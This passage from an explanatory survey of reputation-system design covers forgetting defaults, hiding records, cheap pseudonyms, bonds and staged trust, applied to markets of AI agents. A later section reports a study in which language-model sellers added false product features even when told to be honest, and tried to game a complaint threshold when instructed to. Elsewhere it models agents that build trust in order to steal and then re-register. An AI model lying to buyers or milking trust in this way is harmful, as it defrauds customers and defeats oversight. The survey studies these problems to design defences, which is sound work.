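They favor long negative records mainly because these keep bad sellers out of the pool, not because they deter cheating. In one extension of the model, sellers can work to improve their chance of being good, and the same kind of policy still sustains trade if the work takes little enough effort. Even in this version, though, a seller can't choose to cheat a particular buyer who trusts her.

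### The case for forgetting defaults

Elul and Gottardi (2014), in *Bankruptcy*, study whether credit bureaus should erase defaults, and find that erasing them can help even when borrowers choose how hard to work. In their model, safe borrowers always repay, while risky borrowers sometimes default, and do so more often if they don't work hard. Because only risky borrowers default, a single recorded default shows lenders for certain that a borrower is risky.

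Suppose each borrower needs $100 for a project that returns $150 if it succeeds. A risky borrower succeeds 90% of the time if she works hard, which costs her the equivalent of $20, and 50% of the time if she doesn't. If a lender knows she is risky but expects her to work hard, he has to ask for about $111 back to break even. She would then keep about $39 if the project succeeded. Working hard would be worth $15 to her and slacking about $19, so she would slack. A lender who expects that will refuse the loan.

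A borrower without a default on her record has two reasons to work hard. Lenders charge her less because they think she may be safe, and she can lose future loans if she fails. But even a risky borrower who works hard fails in one project out of ten on average. If the credit bureau never erases defaults, that failure ends her access to credit, even though each further loan would have created $15 of value after subtracting the cost of her effort.

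In the model, the bureau forgets each default with a fixed probability, which has much the same effect as erasing it after a delay. Forgetting reduces the penalty for default, so it weakens a borrower's reason to work before she defaults. After a default, it gives her a clean record to protect again. With these numbers and a β of 0.9, the bureau could forget up to about 91% of defaults before any borrower with a clean record had reason to slack. Elul and Gottardi find that if hard work is burdensome enough, the bureau should forget nothing.

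Forgetting defaults never helps in the model if hard work guarantees success, because every default then means that the borrower slacked. For reputation milking, the argument for forgiveness therefore depends on how many bad outcomes are accidents.

Lenders would not choose to forget old defaults on their own, because each one benefits from knowing about them. US law lets credit bureaus report a bankruptcy for up to ten years. Elul and Gottardi report that in 2007, more than 90% of the 113 countries with credit bureaus had some time limit on negative information.

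They also describe two studies of what happens when such records disappear. Musto found that after a bankruptcy disappeared from their files, Americans with few other credit problems had credit scores 19% higher and credit card limits $1,800 higher. But they were more likely to default than other people with similar scores. Bos and Nakamura found that when Sweden shortened the time limit for keeping such records, lenders became stricter with people who had poor records, default rates rose, and total lending grew. Neither study shows whether the extra defaults were deliberate.

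### Why the two theories disagree

In the conditions they study, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo want bad records to last a long time but not forever, and Elul and Gottardi want the bureau to forget some of them. They disagree more sharply about good records. Elul and Gottardi would keep these indefinitely, but Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo point out that forgetting defaults while keeping successes forever would destroy trade in their own model if average quality is low.

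| Assumption | Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo | Elul and Gottardi |
|---|---|---|
| What a failure reveals | The seller is bad now but may change | The borrower is risky and always will be |
| A typical person without a record | Not worth dealing with when average quality is low | Worth lending to in the cases where forgetting clearly helps |
| What a clean record does | Lets a seller trade and show her quality | Gives a borrower cheaper loans and a reason to work |

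The second row matters most. In the loan example, everyone with a clean record works hard, so lending to them is profitable on average. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo would count this as a market with high average quality, where trade can survive under many rules and good records don't have to be short. Their warning about good records applies to markets where most strangers are a bad risk, which may include an online market with cheap registration and many frauds.

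Neither theory includes an agent who behaves well until her record is good enough to exploit. Elul and Gottardi's risky borrowers have more to lose as their reputation improves, so a good reputation makes them work harder. In the running example, a better score makes exploitation more tempting, so forgetting a milker's betrayal may restore the reputation she wants to exploit next.

### Hiding detail from customers

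A designer can also limit what customers see without deleting anything. In Ekmekci (2011), *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, a central site observes a seller's whole history but announces only a rating. Hiding the history doesn't improve what the seller can earn if everyone knows she is an opportunist, but it does help if customers think she may be committed to good conduct. In that case, a suitable system with a finite number of ratings lets her earn nearly as much as a committed seller would, whatever has happened so far.

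Showing customers only a rating avoids the problem that Cripps and colleagues found, in which customers who see all the evidence eventually recognize an opportunist. Customers who see only a rating can't accumulate enough evidence to become sure. As Elul and Gottardi describe the result, such a system preserves the seller's incentive to maintain her reputation except at the highest rating. A seller with that rating can't rise any further, so she has less reason to make an effort.

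Customers may also undermine a punishment if they know too much about when a seller misbehaved. Bhaskar and Thomas study this problem in a 2019 model of lenders and borrowers with bounded memory. Suppose the rule is that lenders refuse anyone who has defaulted in the last five years. A borrower whose default is nearly five years old will soon have a clean record, so she has a strong reason to repay. A lender who knows how old the default is will want to lend to her early, which shortens the punishment to four years. The same reasoning then applies to a default that is nearly four years old, and so on until no punishment is left.

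Lenders can keep the punishment in place if they see only that a borrower has defaulted within the last five years, not when. Some of these borrowers are almost ready to behave well, but others have just defaulted and would default again. Lenders can't tell them apart, so they refuse them all. In Liu and Skrzypacz's model, by contrast, customers know when the seller last betrayed someone and trust the seller more as time passes.

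Hiding dates can also help dishonest people, such as the seller in Pei's earlier model who cheats once every 20 sales and keeps her customers. Hiding dates therefore supports punishment only if people with a bad mark are, on average, dangerous enough to avoid.

### Seeing what other customers did

Showing customers more can hurt honest sellers in another way. Pei (2022), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, considers customers who see a seller's recent conduct and also whether the previous customer trusted her. If the previous customer didn't trust her, the next one may suspect he had a good reason, even if the seller has just behaved well.

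In the equilibrium Pei constructs, committed sellers are rare and the first customer doesn't trust the seller. Later customers nearly always copy the previous customer. They fear that the seller will exploit a good reputation and be honest only when she needs to rebuild it.

Suppose honest service earns a seller 1 with a trusting customer and loses her 0.5 with a wary one. If she treats a wary customer honestly, the chance that the next one trusts her is 2.6% when β is 0.95, so she waits about 38 rounds on average. When β is 0.99, the chance is 0.5% and the average wait is about 198 rounds. After that, she will be trusted as long as she stays honest, but her losses during the wait cancel out the value of the reputation.

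This is only one of several possible equilibria, and it breaks down if each customer can get strong enough evidence of his own about the seller's current behavior. But it shows that customers' fear of milking alone can deprive a seller of the benefits of honesty, even if she would never exploit her customers.

If customers see only the seller's latest act, this problem disappears in the version of Pei's model where honest service is cheaper to provide to trusting customers than to wary ones. A patient seller can then always earn nearly as much as a committed one.

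### When sellers can erase the bad parts

Remembering bad conduct for longer doesn't help if the conduct never reaches the record. A seller might offer a dissatisfied buyer a gift card to delete a review, or threaten to sue. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, models a seller who can erase each act from the record for less than good service costs. An opportunist can then cheat, erase the evidence and keep a record of only good sales.

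An opportunistic seller can erase bad sales from her record, but this doesn't make the record longer. Committed sellers never erase anything, so they accumulate good sales faster, and customers therefore judge sellers by how many good sales they have. An opportunist will sometimes be honest to lengthen her record. Once it is long enough, she can earn more than a committed seller by cheating and erasing the bad sales.

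Before that, each honest sale has to be worth more to her than cheating and erasing the act, so her prospects have to improve by a minimum amount with every sale. Suppose good service costs her 0.5, erasing an act costs 0.1 and β is 0.95. Her prospects can't improve forever, and with these numbers they can improve by that amount at most 66 times. An opportunist with a clean record therefore never has more than 66 good sales.

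Committed long-term sellers will have far more sales. If sellers make 10,000 sales on average before they leave, less than 1% of committed sellers have 66 or fewer at any moment. Even if only 5% of all sellers were opportunists, they would make up about 89% of the sellers with such short clean records if they always erased their bad acts. Customers would then distrust almost every newcomer.

In equilibrium, some opportunists must therefore reveal themselves early by leaving a bad act on the record. They earn almost nothing afterward, and because they are willing to do this, keeping a clean record can't be worth much more to them. As sellers' expected time in the market grows, an opportunist's expected earnings at the start fall close to zero, but the effect on customers is much smaller.

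Pei also considers whether committed sellers could solve this by showing only part of their records, which would make newcomers look less unusual. This helps only if committed sellers are common enough that customers would trust a seller they know nothing about.

Remembering bad conduct for longer makes erasing it more valuable. In the running example, erasing one exploitation is worth 0.49 to an agent with a perfect score under the first rule and 0.80 under the slower one. A marketplace that keeps bad records for longer may therefore also have to make it harder for sellers to remove complaints.

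### Choosing a rule for the danger

The length of a first burst of cheating depends on how much each bad act lowers the score, and hardly at all on how slowly the score recovers. An agent with a perfect score can exploit twice in a row and stay above 0.9 under both rules given at the start of this section. To stop a burst sooner, a designer has to lower the score more for each bad act.

| Cut after bad conduct | Share of the gap closed by an honest round | Exploitations in a row from a perfect score that keep it at 0.9 or above | Honest rounds from 0.9 before the agent can exploit and stay at 0.9 | Average score of an honest agent with 2% accidents |
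|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2 | 13 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 1% | 2 | 64 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 5% | 0 | It never can | 0.91 |

The last two rules give the honest agent the same average score, because that average depends only on the ratio of the cut to the recovery. But with a cut of 25%, one accident lowers a perfect score to 0.75, and the agent needs 18 honest rounds to win its customers back. Such a slow recovery may be acceptable where a single fraud would do great damage and accidents are very rare.

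Slow recovery suits repeated cycles better, if agents can't erase their bad acts. It lowers the long-run limit on cheating from 10% of rounds to about 2%. Bhaskar and Thomas's point about hiding dates matters here only if customers reason about what an agent will do next. Customers who just follow a score will keep avoiding the agent anyway.

If the greater danger is that honest agents lose their customers, bad records need to expire, as they do in Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's market and Elul and Gottardi's. A designer who prefers to keep the slow recovery can lower the cut-off instead. With a cut-off of 0.8, the honest agent is below it only 1% to 2% of the time, and the long-run limit on cheating is still under 5%. But an agent with a perfect score could then exploit four customers in a row before the others began to leave.

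## What can stop exploitation when a score cannot?

A score deters exploitation only because the agent would lose future business. In three situations that loss is too small, however the score weighs past conduct. The figures below come from the running example with λ = 0.10, β = 0.95 and business proportional to the score.

- The agent knows when it will leave. In its last round, a lower score costs it nothing. An agent with a perfect score does best by staying honest until five rounds remain and then exploiting its customers in all five.
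- The agent can return under a new name. If new names start with a score of 0.95, an agent with a perfect score can exploit once, register again and lose only 0.33 in later profit, which is less than the 0.5 it gained. A longer memory for bad conduct makes no difference, because the bad record stays with the old name.
- One deal is worth more than all the agent's later business. Honest trade from the next round onward is worth at most 19, so even a permanent ban can't deter an agent from a theft that brings in an extra 20.

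### What honest newcomers pay

As in Dellarocas's model, a marketplace can discourage name changes by giving newcomers low scores. In the running example, the agent loses at least as much as it gains only if a new name starts at about 0.92 or below. But an honest newcomer starts there too, and gives up about 0.53 in profit while she builds up her score.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, prove that a market can't avoid much of this loss if new names are free. In their model, people meet in pairs at random, and each can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After every round, some people leave and as many newcomers replace them.

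If names are permanent, the threat that everyone will cheat whoever misbehaved in the previous round is enough to deter misbehavior. This fails when new names are free, because a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. People could instead agree to stop cooperating altogether if anybody cheats, but then one malicious person or one mistake would end cooperation for everyone in the market.

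In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established members who sometimes cheat them. If 5% of people leave each round, the average stay is 20 rounds, and established members have to cheat newcomers about 54% of the time. This lowers a newcomer's first-round payoff by about 1, roughly what a cheat gains before changing names. She gets about half of it back later by collecting dues from others. Her net loss is about 0.51, or 2.6% of what she would have earned with full cooperation. If people stay for only five rounds on average, the loss is 11%.

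The proof that no stable arrangement does much better has two steps. First, established members must earn enough more than newcomers on average, or somebody would cheat and start again as a newcomer. Second, the least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer money from newcomers to established members, who then receive part of what the newcomers lose. A market could try to waive the dues after any round without cheating, but in a large market somebody cheats by mistake in almost every round, so the dues would rarely be waived.

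In practice, dues are milder. Friedman and Resnick mention new eBay sellers who accept lower prices, and newcomers to an online playing-card market who have to send their cards first.

An entry fee would make the dues explicit, and the market could share the money among its members so that none is wasted. But people differ in wealth and in how long they plan to stay, so a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poor or occasional traders.

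Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single name per market. A trusted intermediary would check each applicant's identity, then use a cryptographic "envelope" to sign the new name without seeing it. People could still trade under unsigned names, but nobody would trust those names. Honest newcomers could be trusted from the start, because a cheat could not return as a trusted newcomer. For software agents, the limit would have to apply to the owner, who could otherwise start a new agent for every fraud.

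### When a better reputation makes theft more tempting

A good reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it a reason to stay honest but also more money to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this conflict for agents that can easily replace their identities. An agent's reputation combines its average rating with the depth of the record behind that rating, and it determines how much money customers entrust to the agent each round, up to $1. The agent can either act honestly and keep a fee, or cheat, take a much larger share and continue with a damaged reputation.

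In their main numerical setting, the fee is 6 cents per dollar, the agent can steal 70 cents per dollar, and returning to the market costs it 5 cents. If β is 0.9 and reputations change so slowly that we can treat them as fixed unless the agent cheats and starts again, an honest agent earns the equivalent of ten rounds' fees.

| Money entrusted per round | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and starting again |
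|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.18 | about $0.17 |
| $0.45 | $0.27 | about $0.27 |
| $1.00 | $0.60 | about $0.66 |

An agent with a modest reputation stays honest here, and one with an excellent reputation steals. Under these assumptions, temptation rises with reputation whenever

x > f / (1 − β)

where x is the share the agent can steal and f is its fee. The right side is the value of collecting the fee forever. At β = 0.9 it is 60 cents, less than the 70 the agent can steal. At β = 0.95 it is $1.20, so a better reputation makes the agent more careful. In the running example, temptation always rises with the score. But an agent that loses its whole name has more to lose when its reputation is better, which can outweigh the larger theft.

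The outcome also depends on how much of its reputation a cheat keeps. Suppose an agent with a perfect rating and a full record steals, and each round moves its reputation by 10%. If it keeps its name, its rating falls to 0.9 but its record stays deep, so it loses about 5% of its business. If it has to start again at the model's newcomer level, it loses 99%. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for given values of future business, theft is more tempting when the agent keeps more of its reputation. When they solved the full model by computer, forcing cheats to start again generally reduced the range of reputations at which stealing was the best choice.

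This comparison covers two rules and doesn't let the agent choose between them. An agent that could choose would keep its name after a small theft and drop it after one that ruined its reputation. A market therefore has to detect the theft, take the name away, and start newcomers with a low reputation, which brings back the dues.

The simple condition for rising temptation works well only when reputations change slowly. In the computed solutions, the boundary between honesty and theft almost matched the formula when each round moved a reputation by 0.1%. At 10% or 20%, the boundary differed more from the formula, and temptation could rise with reputation in one range and fall in another.

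### Putting money at risk

A bond is useful in all three situations because the agent loses it now, whatever happens to its name or its future business. Suppose the agent has to post b dollars for every dollar entrusted to it, and each dollar of bond costs it k per round because it can't use the money elsewhere. Gatta and colleagues calculate the smallest bond at which stealing no longer pays more than honesty in the current round:

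b = (x − f − r) / (1 − k)

Here r is the cost of returning to the market, and the agent handles the full $1. With the figures above and a k of 3 cents, the bond is about 61 cents per dollar. An agent leaving for good never pays the 5 cents to return, so its bond has to be about 66 cents. Both figures leave out the effort an agent saves by cheating, so the true minimum may be higher.

A market can require a much smaller bond if its agents care about their future business. In the slow-moving example with β = 0.9, a bond of about 8 cents is enough to keep even the most reputable agent honest. Reputation provides deterrence equal to the difference between 8 and 66 cents, but this deterrence disappears when an agent's end date is known.

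Bonds are expensive for honest agents. A bond of 61 cents costs 1.8 cents a round to maintain, almost a third of the 6-cent fee. Gatta and colleagues also show that a larger bond leads honest agents to put less effort into their work. Extra customers are worth less to an agent that must tie up more money to serve them, so it has less reason to improve its rating. They recommend the smallest bond that prevents theft and suggest paying interest on it.

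When k is greater than 1 − β, tying up money costs so much that a larger bond can make a busy agent more tempted to steal, because it makes honest work less profitable. In the slow-moving case, however, a larger bond never turns an honest agent into a thief as long as honest work remains profitable.

Somebody also has to decide when an agent has cheated. Friedman and Resnick see this as the main drawback of bonds compared with entry fees, which need no judge. An honest agent can also lose its bond by accident. If 2% of its deals go wrong and it forfeits $25 each time, it loses 50 cents per deal on average. In the GPT-4o market, sellers made fewer false claims once they could post bonds, but none seems to have lost one.

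If an agent can steal only the payment, the market can hold the money until somebody has checked the work. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed standard for AI agents that does this. Holding the payment can't protect a customer who has given an agent control of her savings or passwords.

### A registry that records but does not punish

Markets for AI agents already have a public system for names and ratings. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in *ERC-8004* as a standard for blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a name, its Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients, and its Validation Registry is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work.

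Anyone can register an agent under Ethereum's standard, which doesn't cover payments and leaves other systems to reward or penalize validators. According to its specification, people can still inflate an agent's reputation with fake accounts. An agent that cheats may get bad ratings, but the standard doesn't take its money or stop its owner from registering another.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all registrations and feedback on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file and at least one working service. Nobody had yet put the Validation Registry into use on these blockchains.

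The ratings were easy to fake. On each blockchain, one top rating could lift the median rated agent above 90 out of 100, and posting it cost a median of between 0.3 and 5.5 cents. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as apparently coordinated. After they removed these reviewers' feedback, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum had no ratings left, as did 78% and 87% on the other two blockchains. They looked for accounts that got their first money from the same source, so they may also have flagged some honest customers of a shared service.

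The dues that Friedman and Resnick rely on don't work when fake ratings are cheap, because a returning cheat can buy a good record instead of earning it through a period of good behavior, as an honest newcomer must. The cheat therefore doesn't need to milk a reputation.

Owners can also sell their agents' names, which might help prevent exploitation when an agent's last interaction is known in advance. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which a person who is leaving stays honest because she can sell her good name. But a buyer may want the name to exploit the people who trust it.

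*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes limiting how much money customers can lose instead of trying to make the ratings reliable. Agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, like lines of credit. A payment goes through only if a chain of these lines connects the buyer to the seller with enough unused credit. If honest agents have extended two lines of $10 to a group of cheats, the group can have at most $20 of honest agents' money at risk, whether it uses four names or thousands. Good feedback frees the line for another payment, and bad feedback uses it up permanently.

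The limit held in simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities. A typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents to approve. But an agent can earn larger lines through honest work and then take everything they allow, so the system limits the damage from milking but doesn't remove the incentive for it.

### Penalties that a language model notices

All these remedies depend on the agent noticing what it loses by cheating. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, using four language models that wrote product listings in a competitive market. Even when the models were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false.

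The marketplace in this simulation can't check the listings and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. Its penalty is a cut in the seller's score, which reduces her later sales. The penalty has two unusual features:

- It ignores complaint rates below about 7.5%, so that honest sellers don't suffer for mistaken complaints.
- It grows with the seller's reputation, up to 4.6 times the basic penalty, because buyers are assumed to examine a trusted seller's claims less closely and to complain less often.

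Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty and 96% under the beta reputation system. Penalizing trusted sellers more also makes sense against milking, since they have the most business to exploit. The size of the penalty depends on how quickly complaints decline with trust, a rate that Yang and colleagues assumed and did not estimate from real buyers.

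The penalty alone hardly changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when the researchers added a short note after each round in which a seller's score fell. The note told the model to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have hurt them, but didn't mention honesty. A general note at the same moments had almost no effect. A version of the first note that stayed in memory reduced the share of false features by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others.

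Without that memory, the sellers stopped lying while their scores were falling and started again once the scores had recovered. A simpler explanation than reputation milking is that they were responding to the note, which disappeared when the score stopped falling. The pattern would look like milking on a chart, but nothing suggests that the models were honest in order to lie later.

Yang and colleagues also told the models to exploit the rule by lying rarely enough to stay under the complaint limit. The models lied far too much and lost their good scores. A seller that calculated correctly would have escaped the penalty, but could have misled only about 2% of buyers. Newer models may be better at this calculation. The penalty also works through later sales, so it can't deter a seller that is in its last round or about to change names.

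### Starting small

A customer can also protect herself by risking little at first and more as the agent proves reliable. The economist Joel Watson modeled this approach in 1999, with each side doubting the other. *Screening for Mr. Good Bob* (Kreps, 2018) simplifies the problem by making only the customer uncertain, and allows for several kinds of cheat.

Suppose a customer gains 1 from each honest round and loses 7 if the agent betrays her, after which she never deals with it again. Half of all agents are good. The rest dislike honest work, so they lose 1 from each honest round, and they are waiting for a chance to betray her. A betrayal would gain 3 for 70% of them and 25 for the other 30%. These gains and losses are for full stakes and shrink in proportion when the stakes are lower. Everyone's β is 0.9.

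If the customer starts at full stakes, every cheat betrays her immediately, and she can expect to earn 1.5 overall. Her best plan is to start at about 30% of full stakes and raise the stakes in steps until they reach the full amount in the sixth round. This doubles her expected earnings to about 3.1.

A cheat who would gain 3 can do no better than betray her in the first round, because his gain doesn't grow fast enough to make up for more rounds of honest work. She then loses about 2 instead of 7. A cheat who would gain 25 can do no better than wait for full stakes, when she loses 7. She still benefits from the delay, because he has to treat her well for five rounds first.

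Kreps assumes that the customer can commit to her plan for raising the stakes in steps, which may be difficult. Once the impatient cheats have revealed themselves, she has more reason to trust the remaining agents and may want to raise the stakes faster. If the impatient cheats expect this, they will also wait for the higher stakes. A customer who deals with many agents might keep to her plan to protect her own reputation, and a marketplace could write the steps into its rules.

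Reputation milkers are harder to catch than Kreps's cheats because they profit from honest work while they wait. Suppose an agent in the running example earns 1 from an honest round at full stakes and 25 from a betrayal that ends all its business. With β at 0.95, a lifetime of honest work is worth only 20, so the agent will eventually betray its customers. The customers can induce an early betrayal only if they raise the stakes by no more than about 1% per round. If the stakes rise faster, the agent waits until they reach their maximum.

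If the stakes grow by 1% per round, they take about 220 rounds to rise from a tenth of their full size to full size. An honest agent on this schedule would earn the equivalent of 2.5 instead of 20. Friedman and Resnick's objection to slow starts also applies here, since nobody receives the money that honest newcomers lose while the stakes are low.

Dividing the largest deals into installments would be better. If the agent can take only 5 at a time and a theft ends its business, continuing honestly is worth more than any single theft while enough trade remains. Sobel's informant makes the same comparison. When the agent knows that trade will end soon, the remaining trade is worth too little to keep it honest, so the last few installments need a bond or payment after delivery.
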